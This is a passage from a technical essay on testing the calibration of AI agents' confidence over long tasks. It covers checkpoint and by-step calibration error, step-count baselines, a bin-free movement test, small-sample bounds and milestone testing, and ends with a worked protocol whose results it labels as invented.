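Lin and colleagues call their overall figure the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. A checkpoint is any point in a run at which the agent states its running confidence. The figure is the ordinary ECE, computed over the estimates from all runs and checkpoints together. Each estimate is compared with the final outcome of its run, so nobody has to judge whether individual steps were correct.

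Suppose an agent estimates a 50% chance of success at each of two checkpoints, step 1 and step 4. Of 100 runs at step 1, 60 will succeed. Of the 50 still going at step 4, 15 will succeed. Overall, 75 of the 150 estimates come from successful runs, which matches the 50% estimate, so the checkpoint error is zero when the two steps are pooled. But the estimate is 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 4.

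The by-step version applies the same calculation to each step separately, which gives 0.10 and 0.20 here, and reports both the average and the largest error. The signed gap belongs next to them because it shows the direction of the error. It also needs fewer runs, since it compares two averages instead of ten bins. Lin and colleagues excluded steps with fewer than 30 runs from their largest-error figure, which removed steps 5 and 6, where the signed gaps were greatest. Reporting the gap at such steps with the number of runs is better than dropping them.

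Long runs have more checkpoints, so they count for more in the overall error. When Lin and colleagues gave every HotpotQA run equal weight, the error rose from 0.125 to 0.147.

### Comparisons that can mislead

All the checkpoints in a run share one outcome, so fifty runs of 200 steps supply 10,000 estimates but only 50 outcomes. Treating the estimates as independent would make the success rate look about 14 times as precise as it is. Lin and colleagues avoid this mistake by drawing whole runs at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculating the error each time to see how much it varies. They also refit any recalibration curve on each draw, which roughly doubled the uncertainty ranges for the fitted forecasts. If an agent attempts each task several times, a tester should draw whole tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

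Small groups make even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated. If a group contains three estimates of 50%, its success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the gap is at least 17 points and averages 25. The largest error over many steps will therefore often come from a small group. To account for this, Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same number of runs at each step. Its largest error at any step was typically 2.2 times its overall error, and this ratio fell between 1.1 and 5.0 in 95% of the simulations. The HotpotQA agent's ratio was 2.3, which alone is no evidence of a problem at particular steps. After recalibration, its ratio was 9.3, well above the range of 95% of the simulations.

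An agent's confidence can also look informative only because it changes with the step number. Lin and colleagues compared the agent's confidence with a simple rule that predicts success from the number of steps so far.

| Test | AUROC, agent | AUROC, step rule | Checkpoint error, agent | Checkpoint error, step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
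| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On HotpotQA, the agent's small lead in AUROC could be due to chance. In ALFWorld, the step rule was clearly better on both measures, and Llama's confidence was higher on runs that failed. Gemini's confidence ranked its runs better than the step rule, which scored 0.495, but its checkpoint error was more than 0.2 higher than the rule's. A user can make better predictions by counting steps than by relying on most of these agents' percentages, so an agent's confidence is useful only if it adds information beyond the step count. Hathidara's comparison of attempts at the same step number tests this directly.

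Recalibrating Llama's confidence brought its checkpoint error below 0.001, the lowest of any forecast in that test. But the fitted curve was almost flat at 11%, the average success rate over all checkpoints, and its AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a calibration error, a proper score such as the Brier score, and a measure of ranking together.

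The comparison rule must use only what is known at the checkpoint. When Lin and colleagues added the final length of each HotpotQA run, the rule's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. But the final length partly reveals the outcome, since only 13% of the runs that reached the six-step limit succeeded. Grouping checkpoints by the fraction of the run completed also depends on the final length. In the HotpotQA test, the agent looked underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of the run. The first step of a three-step run is a third of the way through, so the first quarter includes only runs of four or more steps, which mostly failed.

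Rules that act on confidence also have to be turned off during the test. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a method that ends a run once its predicted risk of failure reaches a threshold. Suppose a similar rule stops 40 runs in which the agent states 20% confidence, and half of them would have succeeded. If the tester counts those runs as failures, 20% looks too high, when it was actually 30 points too low. If the tester leaves them out, the test can't show how often runs at 20% confidence succeed. *TwinCheck* (2026), which describes a method that can replace an agent's actions, avoids this problem by setting its thresholds on separate tasks where the agent works without any replacements.

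### A test that needs no bins

The checkpoint error depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. Another test uses only how far confidence moves. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in its confidence until the outcome is known add up to p(1 − p) on average. For p = 60%, that is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

Augenblick and Rabin derive this from the rule that calibrated confidence has no predictable drift. Let c(0) be the starting confidence and c(T) the outcome, 1 or 0. Because the expected change at each step is zero,

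E[(c(t+1) − c(t))²] = E[c(t+1)²] − E[c(t)²].

Adding up these terms over the run cancels everything except E[c(T)²] − c(0)². c(T) is the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its expected value is c(0). The total is therefore c(0) − c(0)², which is p(1 − p).

Suppose an agent starts out 60% confident that it will succeed, then runs one test on its work. The test passes 75% of the time, and 80% of the runs that pass succeed. Runs that fail the test never succeed.

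| What happens | Probability | Confidence | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes, run succeeds | 60% | 60%, 80%, 100% | 0.08 |
| Test passes, run fails | 15% | 60%, 80%, 0% | 0.68 |
| Test fails, run fails | 25% | 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.36 |

The average, weighted by probability, is 0.24. It would be the same with ten tests or none, as long as the agent updated correctly.

If the average is too high, confidence tends to move back towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin link this to overreacting to new evidence and neglecting base rates. An agent that says 90% throughout but succeeds half the time has an average of 0.41, when it should be 0.09. If the average is too low, confidence tends to move further from 50%, as when an agent says 70% and succeeds 90% of the time. Underreaction and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring one's existing view, can both cause this.

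The test can't detect miscalibration when an agent always gives 50% confidence, because the agent scores exactly 0.25 whether it succeeds or fails. It would get that score even if it succeeded only 20% of the time. The signed gap between its confidence and its success rate would reveal the error, so a tester needs both measures.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than calibrated forecasts should have. Movement in sports betting prices was close to the expected amount after they removed very rapid changes. They recommend the test only when the squared changes total at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 13 runs if the agent starts each run with an estimate of 60%, and about 150 if it starts at 2%.

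A single run can show that an agent's confidence moves too much, but never that it moves too little. Suppose an agent starts a 100-step task at 50% confidence, with the same small risk of a fatal mistake at every step. If it succeeds, its confidence rises slightly at each step, and the squared changes total only about 0.003. That total is correct because each failed run has one large drop, which raises the average across runs.

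Noise in the stated confidence is a bigger obstacle on long runs. If each statement contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the errors add 2σ² to the expected movement at every step. Over 200 steps, a σ of five percentage points adds 1.0, about four times the 0.24 expected from a calibrated agent starting at 60%. Using five checkpoints instead of 200 cuts the added movement to 0.025, and the p(1 − p) rule still holds for any fixed set of checkpoints. But if users act on the stated percentages, large random swings are a fault in the agent.

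*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in forecasts and subtracts it instead of avoiding it. An error in one forecast that makes the change to it too large makes the next change too small by the same amount. In a calibrated forecaster, the average product of consecutive changes is therefore −σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. In the study, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments in batches and revised their forecasts as results arrived. Even after the correction, every model's forecasts changed too much, most of all after the first results.

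Unlike Akke and colleagues, He and colleagues found that models moved further towards the view they started with. Noise can't explain this result, because noise makes a forecaster appear to overreact. The more likely explanation is that their models were mostly reasoning about information they already had, while Akke and colleagues' models received new data. An agent on a long task does both kinds of updating, so its errors could partly cancel out in the average.

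How well an agent updates its confidence may also depend on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If agents do the same, their confidence would swing too much over routine steps and fall too little when an important test fails. Calculating the excess movement separately for routine steps and important tests would show whether this happens.

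### How little a few long runs can show

Long runs are expensive, so testers usually have few of them. Suppose an agent fails all 30 of its longest tasks. If its true success rate were 9.5%, it would still have a 5% chance of failing all 30, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05. The result is compatible with any true rate up to nearly 10%. A common shortcut estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs. By that rule, testers would need to see about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%.

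Thirty runs are still enough to expose serious overconfidence. An agent with a true 40% chance of success on each run would fail all 30 in fewer than one in four million such tests. A tester who sees 30 failures can therefore reject a stated confidence of 40%, but can't tell whether the right figure is 1% or 8%.

With only ten runs, the range of possible success rates is very wide. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists ranges calculated with the Wilson interval, a standard method. Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%, and five successes with a rate from 24% to 76%.

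Repeated attempts at the same tasks give less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. If 30 failures come from five attempts at each of six tasks, and every task either always succeeds or always fails, the tester has only six independent results. The upper limit on the success rate then rises from 10% to 39%.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports 20 new attempts, with up to 60 tool calls each, at four tasks that an agent had failed on every attempt with 30 calls. The only success came at call 17. If the attempts were independent, the chance of a success after call 30 could still be up to 13.9%, and because they covered only four tasks, it could be higher. Seventeen attempts ended because the agent produced three invalid tool responses in a row, so most of the 20 attempts provide little evidence about whether more time would help an agent that keeps working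 properly.

Measuring discrimination takes still more runs because it requires both successes and failures. Bouchard and Chauhan treat their rankings of confidence methods as unresolved when fewer than 20 runs have the rarer outcome. At a 5% success rate, getting 20 successes takes about 400 runs. Even then, their AUROCs were typically uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction.

Data are also scarce late in a run, since few runs get that far. *Dream2Discern* (2026) predicts failure by comparing a run's score with the scores of past successful runs at the same step. Beyond the last step that at least 20 of those runs reached, it reuses the scores from that step. This lets it keep giving warnings, but it assumes that a normal score at step 80 is still normal at step 200. Combining neighbouring steps, such as 101 to 200, would use the data that do exist but would hide changes within the group.

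### Beyond the longest measured task

If a task is too long to test in full, testers can learn about it by testing its parts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for dangerous tasks, where the aim is to show that an agent is unlikely to succeed. The tester divides the task into milestones and starts the agent from a prepared state at each one.

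Suppose the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, that record is compatible with a success rate as high as about 9% at every milestone, or 0.006% for passing all four in a row. In deployment the agent can keep trying, so its chance of completing the task also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. That chance stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but the record supports the same limit for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress. Coding agents are often closer to the second case, because they usually keep the files they have already written.

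The calculation assumes that, whatever has happened earlier in a real run, the agent never does better than it does from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests can't check this. The assumption could fail if, for example, an agent learns something at the first milestone that helps with the third. For an ordinary user, the greater risk is that an agent does worse in a real run. Peng and colleagues' agents, for instance, repaired fewer bugs in code they had already changed.

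Another approach is to extend a curve of success rate against task length. A tester can fit several curves to the shorter tasks, use them to predict the success rate on held-out longer tasks, and then run those tasks to check the predictions. If a curve predicts well from 3 hours to 12, that is some reason to trust it at 24 hours, less reason to trust it at a month, and very little reason to trust it for another kind of work.

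The disagreement between curves matters more for some decisions than for others. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, the curves considered earlier put the chance of success on a 16-hour task between 0.002% and 6%. Both are too low to rely on a single run. But over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 0.1% on the lowest curve and 95% on the highest. A company that can check results easily, or a regulator worried about a dangerous ability, would need to know which curve is right.

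An agent's confidence before a task is easy to measure at any task length, because asking for an estimate doesn't require running the task. If the estimate is far above every plausible curve of success rate against task length, a tester can call it overconfident without running any long tasks.

### A worked protocol

The results in this example are invented. A company wants to know how far to trust one coding agent's confidence on tasks that take a skilled person about 10 minutes, 45 minutes, 3 hours and 12 hours. It proceeds as follows:

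1. Before any runs, it chooses the tasks, the number of runs and the tests that define success. The agent attempts each task once, so no task counts twice.
2. It asks for the probability of success before the start and again after steps 50, 100 and 200 if the run gets that far.
3. It turns off restarts and early stopping.
4. For each length and checkpoint, it records the number of runs, the signed gap, the Brier score and the AUROC. It compares them with a rule that knows only the task's length and the step number.
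5. It fits curves to the three shorter lengths and keeps the 12-hour tasks to test their predictions.

| Task length | Runs | Confidence before the start | Successes | 95% range for the success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 90% | 92 | 85% to 96% | −2 points |
| 45 minutes | 100 | 85% | 74 | 65% to 82% | +11 |
| 3 hours | 60 | 76% | 24 | 29% to 53% | +36 |
| 12 hours | 30 | 65% | 0 | 0% to 11% | +65 |

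Over all 290 runs, the agent's confidence is 17 points too high on average. Subtracting 17 points at every task length would make its confidence too low on the shortest tasks and leave it 48 points too high on the longest.

On 10-minute tasks, the company can use the agent's average confidence without adjusting it. With only eight failures, it can't yet tell whether the agent's confidence is lower on the tasks that fail. It also can't leave critical work unchecked, because the range excludes a 98% success rate. Showing that the rate is at least 98% would take 149 successes in a row.

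The agent is overconfident on 45-minute tasks, but it has enough successes and failures to fit a correction for this length and to measure how well its confidence separates the two. Suppose the AUROC is 0.70, with a 95% range from 0.58 to 0.82. The company could then use the corrected confidence to decide which results to check first, but the range is too wide to justify skipping checks on the rest.

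For 3-hour tasks, the company should replace the agent's 76% with the measured 40%. It should also change the running confidence. Suppose 40 of the 60 runs reach step 100, the agent's stated confidence there averages 72%, and eight of those 40 runs succeed. A rule based only on task length and step number would give 20%, and the company should use that figure until the agent's estimates are more accurate. The movement test also shows a problem, because the squared changes in confidence total about 21, while calibrated forecasts with the same starting confidence would total about 11. Most of the excess comes from failed runs in which confidence stayed high until the end.

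The agent had no successes on 12-hour tasks, which rules out its 65% estimate but doesn't show that success is impossible. The company should record the chance of success as below about 10%. Without any successes, it can't fit a correction or measure discrimination at this length.

The 12-hour runs also help choose between the curves. The next table shows three curves that all fit the shorter tasks within the margin of error.

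| Task length | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.83 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| 45 minutes | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 hours | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 12 hours (held back) | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| 40 hours (no runs) | 5% | 0.04% | 0.0005% |

If METR's curve were exactly right, the agent would have a 1% chance of failing all 30 of the 12-hour tasks. The chance is 18% under the Weibull curve and 45% under a constant hazard. The results count against METR's curve with these settings, although a slightly steeper version would fit better. They can't distinguish between the other two.

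Suppose the agent then gives 40-hour projects an average 58% chance of success. The company has no runs of that length, but even the most optimistic curve gives 5%, so it should reject the estimate. It could still divide such a project into 45-minute pieces, a length at which it has measured both the success rate and the agent's confidence, and check each piece before the agent continues. It should try this on a few projects first, because the 45-minute tests started from clean code and the later pieces of a project would not.
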